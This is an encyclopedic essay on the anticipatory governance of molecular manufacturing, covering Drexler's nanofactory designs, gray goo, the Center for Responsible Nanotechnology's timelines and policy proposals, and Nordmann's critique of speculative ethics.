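# Anticipatory governance of molecular nanotechnology and other capabilities that never arrived

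## What molecular manufacturing was meant to be, and what nanotechnology became

Molecular manufacturing is a proposed way to build large products with every atom in its designed position, using programmable machines, each far smaller than a living cell, to join molecules at chosen places. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler worked out the idea, also called molecular nanotechnology or atomically precise manufacturing, between 1981 and 1992. Nobody has built such a system, but from the mid-1980s a small number of people thought that somebody would, and that the results would include very cheap goods, very cheap weapons and possibly machines that would consume all living things. In the 2000s governments, universities and small non-profit organisations began preparing society for "nanotechnology", a word that by then covered Drexler's proposal along with a great deal of ordinary chemistry,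 physics and engineering. The rules that remain in law concern this ordinary science and engineering.

### From proteins to a factory on a desk

Drexler started with the molecular machines that cells already contain. The ribosome, for example, reads a genetic message and links amino acids in the order it specifies, and the chain then folds into a protein. In *Molecular Engineering* (1981), Drexler argued that people who learned to design proteins could build molecular machines that held reactive chemical groups and positioned them with atomic precision. Those machines would then build better ones from tougher materials. According to the Foresight Institute, a non-profit Drexler co-founded in 1986 to promote the idea, engineers would have machines capable of very general three-dimensional synthesis after several generations.

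The chemistry involved is called mechanosynthesis. A tool brings molecules together at a chosen spot, whereas in an ordinary reaction they drift about and react where they happen to meet. The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?*, written by researchers who hope to build one, describes a short cycle in which the tool comes down on the workpiece, adds or removes one or more atoms, withdraws, picks up a fresh load and returns. Most designs put all this in a vacuum to keep stray molecules out of the reaction.

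In his popular 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, Drexler put the tool on the end of a robot arm and called the device an assembler. Freitas and Merkle (2004) reproduce the main passage in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. The assembler is a box with a stubby arm about a hundred atoms long. Conveyors bring it molecules, and it mechanically reads a tape that specifies where the arm should move and when it should change tools. Drexler estimated that an arm fifty million times shorter than a human one could move back and forth about fifty million times as fast, so a million movements a second would be slow.

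If the tape describes the assembler itself, the product is another assembler. Drexler estimated that the parts of a complete self-copying machine would total under 150 million atoms, then allowed a billion for safety. At a million atoms a second, one copy takes 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. The number of machines doubles in each such interval, so after ten hours and 36 doublings there are about 68.7 billion. Drexler added that the machines would weigh a ton in less than a day, and his arithmetic is right. A billion carbon atoms weigh about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms, so a tonne of replicators is about 5 × 10¹⁹ machines, which takes about 66 doublings, or a little over 18 hours.

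Drexler soon gave up the free-standing assembler. His 1992 technical book, *Nanosystems*, instead describes a fixed factory, which later writers call a nanofactory. This desktop machine would carry out molecular manufacturing and could make copies of itself. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, Drexler (2006) later called the use of tiny self-replicating machines needlessly complex and inefficient.

In the 1992 design, as Freitas and Merkle describe it, small organic molecules enter in solution, and a sorting mechanism selects and orients them. Mill-like machinery builds them into blocks of up to a micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre). Robot arms join the blocks into bigger blocks, and larger, slower arms join those, through ten stages of machinery in all. Drexler called this convergent assembly and illustrated it with a car that robots build from a thousand pieces, each of which smaller robots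 build from a thousand smaller pieces, and so on. Ten levels are enough to get from molecules to the car, because 1,000¹⁰ is 10³⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in a car. The factory as a whole can copy itself if it can make every kind of part it contains, although no single arm can.

People thought molecular manufacturing was worth preparing for because of its projected performance. *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, from a 2015 investigation by the charity evaluator GiveWell, reprints the list of figures from *Nanosystems*. Each device would perform more than a million mechanosynthetic operations a second. A system would assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (about 2 hours and 47 minutes). Production systems could double the stock of productive equipment in the same time. At 3 per cent annual growth, that stock would take about 23 years to double.

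A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, and one device working at a million operations a second performs 10¹⁰ operations in 10,000 seconds. At one atom per operation, the factory needs about 5 × 10¹⁵ devices working in parallel to assemble a kilogram in that time. Nobody could install that many by hand, which is why the factory's ability to make its own parts matters so much.

If a nanofactory took a day to copy itself, and every copy did the same, one factory would become 1,024 after ten days, about a million after twenty, and about 1.07 billion after thirty. Half of those would be built on the last day. At the much faster rate in "Nanosystems", the same thirty doublings would take three and a half days.

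The arithmetic assumes that every factory only copies itself and has a constant supply of feedstock, electricity, cooling and floor space. If each factory weighs a kilogram, a billion of them contain over a million tonnes of material, half of it needed on the last day. Limits on transport and electricity would slow real growth well before day thirty. But even much slower growth would leave a government only weeks or months between the first working machine and very many of them, and a government can rarely write, pass and enforce a law in that time. People who accepted the premise therefore had good reason to want the preparation done beforehand.

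The chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley, among others, publicly argued that the premise was false. The early part of Drexler's 1981 route did come about, and by 2006 he could report that designing and making a new protein took weeks. Mechanosynthesis has progressed far more slowly. Megan Cowie and colleagues, in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026), used a scanning tunnelling microscope, an instrument with a tip fine enough to act on single molecules, to place two-carbon units at chosen sites on a silicon surface. They repeated the step to build short carbon chains. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026) describes adding carbon and removing silicon atoms at chosen positions on a silicon surface. This is the chemistry Drexler had in mind, but so far it has made only a few bonds. A nanofactory would have to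 make some 10²⁵ such bonds in an afternoon and then assemble the results into machinery.

### Gray goo, and why a nanofactory is something else

Gray goo is a scenario in which free-living self-replicating machines consume the living world to make more of themselves. In "Engines of Creation", Drexler described artificial "plants" that could crowd out real plants with leaves no better than solar cells, and tough artificial "bacteria" that could outcompete real bacteria by feeding on almost anything. Repeated doubling would turn a few such machines into enough to consume the living world. *You have been 'grey gooed'* (Drexler, 2004) explains that the book included this worst case because readers who heard only about cures for cancer might ignore the dangers.

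A machine of this kind needs abilities that a nanofactory lacks. It has to find raw material in soil, leaves or flesh and break it down into usable molecules. It also has to gather its own energy, move around, carry its own instructions, and keep working in rain, dirt and sunlight. A nanofactory sits on a desk, runs on mains electricity and a purified feedstock such as propane or acetylene, has a cooling system, and stops when someone unplugs it. In 2004 Drexler wished he had started earlier with the picture of a bulky machine with a fan and rubber feet, and "no more mobility than a desktop printer". He also regretted the name "grey goo", which he thought too catchy.

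By then Drexler and Chris Phoenix, a fellow advocate of molecular manufacturing, had published a paper arguing that factories of this kind are simpler and more efficient than small replicators, so nobody has a commercial reason to do the hard engineering that a runaway replicator would require. They had an interest in calming people down, since gray goo had become an embarrassment to their cause, but the argument does not depend on trusting them. Foraging in the wild is a difficult extra ability that would not benefit a manufacturer. The argument does not rule out somebody building a runaway replicator on purpose. Both men told GiveWell that runaway replicators are physically possible in principle, though they thought other dangers were more likely and likely to come sooner.

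Those other dangers come from what owners would do with nanofactories. GiveWell guessed that the most worrying products would be new kinds of drones, and centrifuges for enriching uranium that would be much easier to make than today's. Both this fear and the fear of gray goo depend on machines multiplying by copying themselves, but they have little else in common. Gray goo would be out of anyone's control, whereas nanofactories would be under their owners' control and dangerous because there may soon be a great many owners.

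### How the word came to mean something else

The Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi used the term "nanotechnology" in 1974 for machining surfaces to a finish finer than a nanometre (a millionth of a millimetre), as the physicist Jones (2011) points out in *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?*, although Drexler has said that he introduced the term in 1986. Jones, a long-standing critic of Drexler's designs, still credits Drexler's writings with making the word widely known.

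Many scientists were already working on very small things when the word "nanotechnology" caught on. Colloid chemists studied fine particles in liquids, physicists confined electrons in thin layers of semiconductor, chip makers etched ever finer circuits, and Smalley and two colleagues had discovered fullerenes, the football-shaped carbon molecules, in 1985. According to Drexler, these researchers found that calling their work nanotechnology attracted much more interest. Public money then gave them a stronger reason to use the word. Britain had a government nanotechnology programme from 1988. In 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates US federal research in the field, and governments in Europe and Asia followed.

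The science writer Ed Regis, in Edge's *Molecular Manufacturing*, treats the word's change of meaning as a kind of theft. He complains that "nanotechnology" has shrunk to mean "small-particle chemistry" and is used to sell motor oil, sunscreen, lipstick, ski wax and a $420 face cream with gold in it. Jones thinks this account is much too simple. The older fields had their own histories, heroes and, in some cases, products, and they kept most of their identity after they took the new name. Microelectronics had transformed computing before talk of nanotechnology peaked. Makers of industrial powders had steadily learned to control the size of titanium dioxide particles, and that work led to sunscreens without the use of assemblers. Jones is more convincing on the history, but he agrees that established fields relabelled themselves when money became attached to the word, which matters to anyone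 trying to find out what governments were preparing for.

The official US definition, which GiveWell quotes, settled the broad meaning of nanotechnology as the understanding and control of matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, where unusual phenomena make new applications possible. Because this definition depends mainly on size, it would cover a nanofactory as well as some sunscreens.

Most products sold as nanotechnology contain engineered nanomaterials, which are materials deliberately made with structures of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, such as carbon nanotubes and nanoscale titanium dioxide. Small size can change how a substance behaves. For example, the colour of a quantum dot's glow depends on the diameter of the dot, which is a tiny semiconductor particle. Chemical reactions take place at surfaces, and a gram of particles 10 nanometres across has a thousand times the surface area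 of a gram of the same substance in particles 10 micrometres across. Toxicologists therefore have good reason to ask whether a powder that is safe in coarse form is still safe in fine form, in the lungs, on the skin or in a river. However, these materials cannot copy themselves or build equipment such as centrifuges.

As early as 1995, Nelson and Shipbaugh distinguished nanotechnologies from molecular manufacturing in *The Potential of Nanotechnology for Molecular Manufacturing*, a study for the research organisation RAND. They described nanotechnologies as tools for measuring and manipulating things at the nanoscale, and molecular manufacturing as one thing people might do with those tools. Twenty years later, GiveWell limited its inquiry to atomically precise manufacturing, partly because it knew of no argument that other forms of nanotechnology could cause a global catastrophe.

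Confusing the two meanings of "nanotechnology" can distort the history in either direction. Preparation for nanofactories looks enormous and very wasteful if it includes every dollar spent on "nanotechnology and society", and successful if it gets credit for every rule on nanoparticles. Counting a budget or a rule in this way requires evidence that it had something to do with molecular manufacturing, and use of the word "nanotechnology" is not evidence of that.

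### Preparing while the effects are unknown

David Collingridge, a British scholar, described what is now called Collingridge's dilemma in "The Social Control of Technology" (1980), before anyone applied it to nanotechnology. Early in a technology's life, people can change its course cheaply but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, factories, jobs, laws and habits have grown up around it, and change is slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was the motor car. In the early 1900s, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

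Molecular manufacturing is an extreme case of the Collingridge dilemma. If the doubling times were anywhere near right, the early period when control is easy would end within weeks of the first working nanofactory, so the only comfortable time to act was before one existed. At that point, however, people knew neither what its effects would be nor whether it would ever exist. Collingridge wrote about technologies that arrive, but anyone who prepares for a nanofactory also risks wasting the effort.

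One response to the dilemma, called anticipatory governance, was to build society's capacity to manage a new technology while people could still steer it, through foresight, public engagement and work inside laboratories. Its best-known home was the Center for Nanotechnology in Society at Arizona State University, which developed as Congress was making societal questions part of the federal nanotechnology programme through a 2003 act. Others prepared more directly by forecasting when nanofactories would arrive and asking what governments should do before then.

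The nanofactory never arrived, but that alone does not settle whether preparing for it was right. The effort may have been useful, either because it left behind knowledge, institutions or rules that served other purposes, or because it was a reasonable precaution against something nobody could rule out. It may have been harmless: a few small organisations wrote papers, some scholars held workshops, and little would have gone differently without them. Or it may have been wasteful or worse, because it drew money and expert attention away from materials already on sale and taught the public and its representatives to worry about the wrong thing.

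## The case for preparing early: the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology and its timelines

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small non-profit in New York, made the fullest case for preparing early. Mike Treder, who had managed technology and communications companies, founded it in December 2002 with Chris Phoenix, its director of research. In its first announcement, the center hoped for a world that used nanotechnology widely for good purposes and administered it effectively to limit the bad ones (Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, 2003). The founders used "nanotechnology" to mean molecular manufacturing. They thought the safety of nanoparticles also mattered, but much less.

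### The argument and its deadline

Treder (2005) made most of the case for preparing early in a few paragraphs of *A Time to Prepare*, starting with feasibility. Treder argued that theorists had studied programmable chemical fabrication intensively and nobody had yet found a problem, so general-purpose manufacturing by self-copying machines "appears to be inevitable". This conclusion is too quick, because Smalley thought he had found a problem, and a design can survive every objection on paper and still be beyond anyone's ability to build.

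Phoenix made a more careful case in *Time and Nanotech*, a letter to the magazine *The Scientist*. Phoenix accepted that many scientists were unsure whether molecular manufacturing would work, and called that an appropriate position. But Phoenix argued that a chemical system not much better than a ribosome could transform several industries, and that nobody could rule out a system that made large products and copies of itself. Effects on that scale would need planning well in advance. Sceptics have to answer this version of the argument because it requires only that molecular manufacturing be probable enough to justify some effort, not that it be inevitable.

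The Center argued that finished factories would multiply within weeks, and that development might accelerate even before the first factory existed. Phoenix's March 2005 paper, *Molecular Manufacturing: Step by Step*, divided the work into three stages. Engineers would first make precise molecular structures under computer control, then use nanoscale tools to make more such tools, and finally join nanoscale products into large ones, which leads directly to a desktop factory. In the paper's press release, Phoenix warned that success in the early stages could bring on the last and most dangerous one surprisingly fast. A government that waited for an unmistakable sign might therefore see it too late to do much.

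Treder then argued that existing institutions could not keep up. He wrote that a nanofactory could build networked computers for everyone in the world for less than a million dollars, and that enough cameras for governments to watch everyone's every move would cost another million. The same machine could make medical robots or untraceable weapons. He expected hasty laws to make things worse. A small nanofactory would be easy to smuggle and just as dangerous once smuggled, so a harsh ban would create a black market, which would take constant surveillance to stamp out. He concluded that governments should settle their policy before anyone had a working nanofactory.

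Even if all this was true, the Center's case for acting immediately depended on when nanofactories would arrive. In *CRN at Five Years Old*, a review of the Center's record, Treder (2008) conceded that unless the Center could show that nanofactories were coming soon, its other positions might be "only of academic interest", at least for a long time. He was right. A nanofactory due in 2100 raises the same problems as one due in 2015, but people could work on them in 2070, when they would know far more, and spend the money on something else in the meantime. If the factory is ten years away and a treaty takes ten years to negotiate, the work has to start at once.

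### Three remedies

People who agreed about the danger disagreed about what to do. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, wanted to stop the research, and explained why in a *Wired* essay, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (Joy 2000). He had read and enjoyed Drexler in the 1980s, but physicists then persuaded him that the technology might never work, or at least not soon. In the summer of 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, in which single molecules serve as circuit elements, had become practical. Joy went back to Drexler's book and decided that the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within 20 years. The inference was loose, since a molecular switch is a long way from a machine that builds copies of itself.

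Joy feared genetic engineering and robotics as well as nanotechnology. All three might produce things that copy themselves, and none needs a scarce material such as uranium, so knowledge alone could be enough to cause mass destruction. He rejected Drexler's idea of a defensive shield, a kind of immune system for the biosphere, because the shield might attack the biosphere itself. He proposed instead what he called relinquishment, which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. His precedent was the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons. Such weapons take enormous effort to create, but others can then copy them easily, so the country was safer if it never created them.

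Joy acknowledged that this would be hard to enforce. Forbidden work is harder to detect the more it resembles permitted work, and companies would be doing the permitted work for profit all over the world. He accepted that verification would have to be on an unprecedented scale, and that people would lose some privacy and companies some of their secrets. He also wanted scientists to adopt something like the Hippocratic oath and to blow the whistle on colleagues. A paper in the National Academies' *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering* (2004) lists the environmentalist Bill McKibben and the political theorist Francis Fukuyama as having joined his call.

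The Foresight Institute held a workshop on research guidelines in Monterey, California, in February 1999, with Drexler among the participants, and published the first public version of the guidelines in June 2000. It argued that a ban would backfire, because if it worked on 99.99 per cent of the world, the remaining 0.01 per cent would develop the technology alone. Freitas and Merkle later added that a ban would mostly slow down the responsible groups, who would otherwise be building defences. Both arguments assume that the few who ignore a ban could develop the technology themselves. That is plausible if a small group can build a nanofactory in private, but much less so if building one takes thousands of specialists and a visible industry.

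Foresight proposed self-regulation instead, modeled on the guidelines that the US National Institutes of Health had issued for recombinant DNA research in the 1970s. Privately funded laboratories followed those guidelines although they did not have to. Foresight's main rule was that no artificial replicator should be able to copy itself in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Designers could ensure this by making the machine depend on a fuel or "vitamin" that does not exist in nature, or by broadcasting its instructions, so that it could not reproduce out of range of the transmitter. They should also encrypt any blueprint the machine carried, so that a single copying error would scramble the whole blueprint instead of producing a working variant that could evolve. Joy took part in a discussion of the draft in May 2000 and proposed that developers be required to carry insurance, which would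 give them a financial reason to comply.

The institute kept revising the guidelines for years. The sixth version, Jacobstein's *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (2006), called for controls by government as well as by practitioners and industry. Jacobstein was still wary of treaties. He argued that a nanofactory is more like chemical technology than like chemical weapons, so treaties might properly cover particular weapons but not the factory. According to the Foresight Institute's *Foresight nanotech R&D guidelines*, a Foresight associate presented this version at a US Senate committee's meeting for people with an interest in nanotechnology. The rules for replicators, including the one on encryption, have never been tested in practice because nobody has built a replicator.

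The Center proposed to distribute nanofactories widely, with built-in technical restrictions on what each one could make, rather than ban the technology or rely on its developers' good sense. In *Molecular Manufacturing: Start Planning* (2003), an article for the Federation of American Scientists, Phoenix wrote that some kind of international administration would probably have to control the technology. In 2006 the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, where Treder was a fellow, published a list of the Center's aims. The first was to prevent an arms race, and the second was to stop any one country, bloc or corporation from monopolising the technology.

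The plan makes sense as a response to the black market Treder feared, because few people would seek out an illegal factory if they already owned a legal one that made nearly everything they wanted. But the locks would have to hold on practically every machine, since a single owner who broke a lock could make unlocked copies, which would multiply as quickly as any other nanofactory. Treder said that the idea almost always got a good reception but admitted that it would be "anything but easy" to carry out. By 2008 he was also open to the possibility that loose networks would manage the technology better than control from above. He even conceded that the main demand of his argument, to have the administration ready before the technology, was "arguably unachievable", though he thought it worth repeating because it drew attention to the problem.

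### From accidents to arms races

Joy had written that gray goo could start with a simple laboratory accident. Within weeks, Freitas (2000) responded with *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, which he described as the first attempt to quantify the danger. "Ecophagy" means the eating of the environment. He considered a replicator of about 70 million atoms, roughly the smallest that could live off other organisms, and assumed it copied itself every 100 seconds. Unchecked, the descendants of one such machine would use up the carbon in all living things in about 7,600 seconds, a little over two hours. Machines drifting on the wind would need about a month to spread around the world, but an attacker could avoid that delay by releasing them in many places at once.

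Heat is a more serious obstacle. Freitas used Drexler's figure of about 100 megajoules of waste heat for every kilogram processed. All living things together weigh about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, so consuming them would release about 5 × 10²³ joules. If the replicators did this in two hours, they would burn their food supply and probably themselves. Over 20 months, the heat released would average about 10¹⁶ watts, roughly 5 per cent of the sunlight falling on the Earth and enough to warm the surface by about 4°C. Freitas thought scientists monitoring the climate would notice such a change immediately. Replicators that worked slowly enough to avoid noticeable warming would need many years. In that time, people could find them by sampling soil, sea and air, and plants would grow back some of what the replicators ate.

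The result depends heavily on the figure of 100 megajoules. Drexler had estimated that nearly reversible chemistry might need only a thousandth of that. Freitas calculated that the final doubling could then take as little as 1,000 seconds without boiling the water in living things, but he replied that nobody had a design anywhere near that efficient. That May, in a mailing-list post titled *New paper on Grey Goo problem*, Peter McCluskey (2000) questioned another assumption, that all of the heat would hold the replicators back.

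Early warning is also of little use without the means to respond. Freitas therefore called for an immediate international moratorium on building machines that forage and replicate, continuous infrared surveillance by satellite, and a long research programme on countermeasures. He thought such machines were highly unlikely to arise by accident, because building them would take long and deliberate effort. He worried more that an attacker might let replicators multiply quietly and then switch them all to destruction. By then, the defenders' only remaining advantage would be whatever they had prepared.

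"Safe Exponential Manufacturing," which Phoenix and Drexler published in *Nanotechnology* in 2004, argued that manufacturers have no use for a foraging replicator. Drexler then called gray goo an "obsolete distraction" and said that the chief danger was what people would choose to do with powerful technologies while competing economically and strategically. He complained that an Australian newspaper confused the two risks, reporting that he saw nothing to fear from nanotechnology and, two sentences later, that he warned of powerful new weapons.

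The change made the danger more believable, but it also weakened some of the proposed remedies. Making a machine depend on an artificial vitamin prevents it from surviving in the wild, but doesn't prevent an owner who supplies the vitamin from using the machine to make missiles. Jacobstein acknowledged in 2006 that the main risks of such factories came from their products, including large quantities of cheap and very strong conventional weapons.

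Phoenix described the military danger in GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014). If one country had a sufficient lead, the exponential growth of its arsenal could give it a decisive advantage. Its rivals would foresee this. The leader might too, and could be tempted to strike first at any country about to catch up. Nuclear deterrence works, when it does, because each side knows roughly what the other can do to it. Phoenix doubted that countries could make a similar calculation about weapons that were so varied and changed so quickly, and he thought attack would be much easier than defence. He also expected somebody to try to make gray goo eventually.

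In the same conversation Phoenix compared two ways the technology might develop. A government could run a secret programme like the Manhattan Project, perhaps without any warning, since it could hire competent physicists and chemists whose absence from the journals nobody would notice. Or hobbyists and academics could build it up gradually and in public. He had changed his mind and now thought the second path was safer, because it had no military component, gave society time to adjust and was less likely to put one country far ahead.

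The reversal is awkward for the case for early preparation, because a government that had followed Phoenix's earlier view would have favoured the path he came to think more dangerous. Which path to encourage is about the most basic question a policy for molecular manufacturing would have to answer. But he could only change his mind because he had started thinking about the question, and he changed it before anyone had acted on his earlier view. By 2014 he was suggesting that a funder should first pay a group of experts to check his and others' analyses.

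### The dates

In August 2003, Phoenix wrote for the Federation of American Scientists that there was very little doubt molecular manufacturing would arrive within three decades, and that it might take as little as ten years, which gives a range of 2013 to 2033. The Center's official timeline was more aggressive, and Treder revised it in early 2008.

| Date of the statement | Might exist | Likely | Almost certain |
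|---|---|---|---|
| January 2005 | by 2010 | by 2015 | by 2020 |
| Early 2008 | by 2010 to 2015 | "more plausibly" by 2015 to 2020 | by 2020 to 2025 |

Treder described the change as a shift of about five years, though each date had become a five-year range that began with the old date. In 2005 the Center estimated that near-certainty was 15 years away, and in 2008 it estimated up to 17 years. Both of the Center's deadlines have since passed.

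Treder did not find the revision discouraging. He said that mainstream scientists, whom he did not name, had meanwhile moved from "never" to the end of the century, then to 2050 at the earliest, and now to perhaps 2030, so the two sides were converging. He also said that the Center and its allies had apparently won the argument about feasibility, leaving only the question of when.

The founders were less sure of the dates than the official timeline suggests. Treder (2006), in *Predicting the Future*, repeated that nanofactories were likely by 2015 and almost certain by 2020. He then wrote that the Center did not claim to predict the future, although "almost certainly by 2020" appears to be a prediction. In an undated essay for Nanotechnology Now, Phoenix argued that nobody could give a sensible timeline for an assembler because too many things could delay it, many of them unrelated to technology.

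What the founders knew seems to conflict with what their argument required. They had told policymakers that immediate action was necessary, but uncertainty about when the technology would arrive is a poor reason to act immediately. It could still justify some inexpensive action, which is roughly the position Phoenix took in his letter to *The Scientist*. In 2014 he told GiveWell that a secret government programme might succeed in as few as ten years after it began. The figure was the same as in 2003, but the ten years now ran from the start of a programme that no government had announced.

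### Studies, a task force and eight stories

The Center's research agenda, "Thirty Essential Studies", had five groups of studies, covering the underlying theory, what the technology might be able to do, how quickly a first small system could lead to a factory, what the factory could make, and policy. The Center wanted all the studies to run in parallel, even though a negative answer on the theory would make the others unnecessary. According to MERLOT's *Nanotechnology*, a catalogue entry for teachers, this was because the Center's preliminary conclusions pointed to a crisis. Its timelines therefore affected how it planned the research, since studying everything at once makes sense only for people who think they are short of time.

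The founders got some official attention. Phoenix (2005) notes in *Developing Molecular Manufacturing* that the Center presented an early version of the paper that February, by request, to a committee organised by the US National Academy of Sciences, which was preparing an investigation of molecular manufacturing that Congress had ordered.

That August the Center set up a task force to write comprehensive policy recommendations. *New Task Force to Study Nanotech Implications* (Treder, 2005) lists among its charter members the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the science-fiction writer David Brin, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Jerome Glenn, who directed a United Nations University project on the future. The Society of Manufacturing Engineers and an association of police futurists also joined. Treder justified the timing by pointing to a new project to draw up a technical roadmap for molecular manufacturing,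 arguing that policy work should not fall behind the engineers' planning.

In 2007 the Center turned to scenarios. Over several months, more than 50 people from six continents used teleconferences, online chat and shared documents to write eight accounts of how molecular manufacturing might emerge. *Nanotechnology Tomorrows* stresses that these were not predictions. Planners were supposed to compare them and look for policies that would hold up in several futures, since a response that works well in one may be dangerous in another. This is a more modest use of foresight than the timeline, and a better one. However, the organisers' single guideline was to expect nanofactories no later than 2022, so the scenarios varied in almost everything except this assumption, which was the most important one.

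In *A Goal Postponed*, a scenario from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, the success of early research repeatedly delays molecular manufacturing. By 2018, laboratories routinely build fixed structures with billions of atoms in their proper places, which greatly improves sensors and electronics. Each success draws money and interest away from the original goal of machines that build machines, and officials redefine "molecular manufacturing" to mean what laboratories can already do. The few people still trying to build a nanofactory lose funding with every delay, which causes further delays. In 2022 they announce a complete blueprint and promise a working system in a few more years, but most people reply that they have heard such promises before.

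The Center's scenario of disappointment was a shrewd guess about words, money and attention, and officials had already stretched the term "nanotechnology" in much the same way. But even this scenario was too optimistic about the chemistry. In it, researchers can add carbon atoms to diamond at chosen positions by 2012 and build a small piece of diamond in 2018, whereas the published work of 2026 describes short carbon chains on silicon.

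Treder ended his 2008 review by saying that the Center should step back and decide what it most wanted to achieve in the next five years. The Center seems to have become less active after that. Phoenix still used the title of director of research when he spoke to GiveWell in 2014. The Center had predicted that nanofactories would almost certainly exist by 2020. A copy of its website saved in June of that year has a donation link and advertises the 2007 scenarios as new.

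## The case that the effort was misdirected: the critique of speculative ethics

While the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology was urging governments to hurry, several philosophers and scientists concluded that the Center and many academic ethicists were working on the wrong problems. Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science at the Technical University of Darmstadt, made this case most fully. In *If and Then* (2007), he attacked what he called speculative ethics, ethical debate that treats a merely possible technology as if it were on its way. His main target was talk of human enhancement, such as indefinitely long lives and direct links between minds and machines. His other examples include mind-reading devices, criminal liability for intelligent machines, and molecular manufacturing, and some of his arguments fit molecular manufacturing much better than others.

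### From "if" to "then"

Nordmann criticises sentences that begin with a technology somebody might develop and end with a consequence that needs attention now. By the end, the reader has stopped asking whether the technology will come. He calls this foreshortening the conditional, and his clearest example concerns ageing. He accepts that if people could stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was tantamount to murder. In the foreshortened version, anyone who doubts that medical research can stop ageing within a relevant period is complicit in murder. This places a duty on people living today, although nobody has shown that the research is likely to succeed.

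His example from molecular manufacturing is the claim that if the technology were achievable within 20 to 50 years, "we need to prepare for an age of global abundance" and reorganise our economies. He calls this one of the main tenets of the "so-called" Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. The paraphrase is loose, because the Center's official dates were much earlier and it worried at least as much about an arms race as about abundance. But the criticism fits Treder, who argued that the technology was inevitable because its designs had not been refuted, and then drew policy conclusions from that.

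Treder's first step also reverses the burden of proof, because it leaves sceptics to find the flaw in the nanofactory. Nordmann criticises a similar reversal in a different case. People who want action on global warming have to produce evidence that the threat is real, but he complains that the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord expect people who won't prepare for cognitive enhancement to show that they are not simply biased towards the status quo.

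Nordmann also uses global warming to show how to treat an "if" properly. When people heard that the Netherlands would be under water within decades if warming continued, they asked whether the trend would continue and whether anyone could stop it, rather than working out an ethics for a flooded country. The equivalent question about a nanofactory is whether anyone could build one. According to *Against nanoethics*, a post on Richard Jones's blog Soft Machines, Nordmann wanted a scientific academy to report on that question, an idea he credited to Jürgen Altmann. The Center did not want policy work to wait for the answer.

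An advocate of preparation can answer the charge of foreshortening by making the claim explicitly conditional again, as Phoenix did in his letter to *The Scientist*. This probably would not have satisfied Nordmann, who objected to similar reasoning about artificial intelligence. Bostrom had written in 2006 that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI rested on a big assumption that could well be false, so people should consider the alternative. Nordmann read this as moving from "not certainly impossible" to "as likely as not". The passage he quotes does not go that far, and considering the possibility in 2006 now looks sensible.

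Still, Nordmann had a point, because too many things cannot be ruled out for anyone to prepare for them all. Phoenix's argument that nobody could rule out nanofactories is valid, but it doesn't justify working on them rather than on something else without some estimate of how likely they are.

### What physics permits and what people can build

Nordmann thought advocates based their estimates on the wrong kind of possibility. He distinguished physical possibility, which covers everything that does not flatly contradict the laws of nature, from technical possibility, which covers what humans can build. He drew on a similar distinction by Alasdair Urquhart, who had complained that philosophers of mind argue from imaginary machines without asking how much computation they would need. A program that passes the Turing test may exist as a mathematical object even if nobody could ever build a computer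 to run it.

Drexler's calculations in "Nanosystems" were mostly about physical possibility. Even if they are all right, somebody still has to make the first tools, keep the error rate down, get from each generation of machines to the next, and pay for it all. Soft Machines quotes Nordmann as saying that he was "overtaxed" as a citizen if he had to prepare for humans soon engineering everything that a few laws of nature allow.

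This is the paper's strongest argument against the Center. Because of it, a well-informed person could accept Drexler's physics and still expect no nanofactories by 2020. But it does not show that nanofactories are technically impossible. People usually find out what they can build by trying, and they can build more as their tools improve. Advocates could also point to the ribosome, which proves that programmable molecular assembly works in at least one chemistry, though a very different one from the diamond and vacuum of Drexler's factory. The distinction is a good reason to give nanofactories lower odds and later dates, and to consult chemists before ethicists.

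Adam Keiper's essay *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* (The New Atlantis, spring 2007) breaks the uncertainty into steps. An imagined technology may not be possible. If it is possible, it may never happen. If it happens, it may differ from what people anticipated, and even if it is roughly as anticipated, it will have unintended consequences. Keiper gives no numbers, but even odds on each of the first three steps would leave a one-in-eight chance that the anticipated technology arrives. For nanofactories by 2020, the odds at some steps were surely much worse than even. The last step is a weaker objection, because a technology with unexpected effects may need more preparation, or at least a more flexible kind.

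Keiper also doubted that the Center's remedies were practical, and asked how nanotechnology arms control could come about before the weapons existed. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is a partial precedent, since it banned nuclear weapons in orbit before any country had stationed one there. But its negotiators knew that warheads and rockets worked, and could say precisely what they were banning. A treaty on nanofactories would have had to define a machine that nobody had fully designed, and verify its absence.

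### A shortage and then a glut

In 2003 Anisa Mnyusiwalla, Abdallah Daar and Peter Singer of the University of Toronto warned that the ethics of nanotechnology was lagging behind the science. They claimed that the only way to avoid a moratorium on nanomaterials was to close the gap immediately. Six years later, in *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) described the response: a dedicated journal, at least ten books, more than 100 papers and reports, and many networks and projects. This ended the shortage, but they thought the new market for nanoethics had produced too much speculative work, and that a new gap had opened because most nanoethics was too futuristic.

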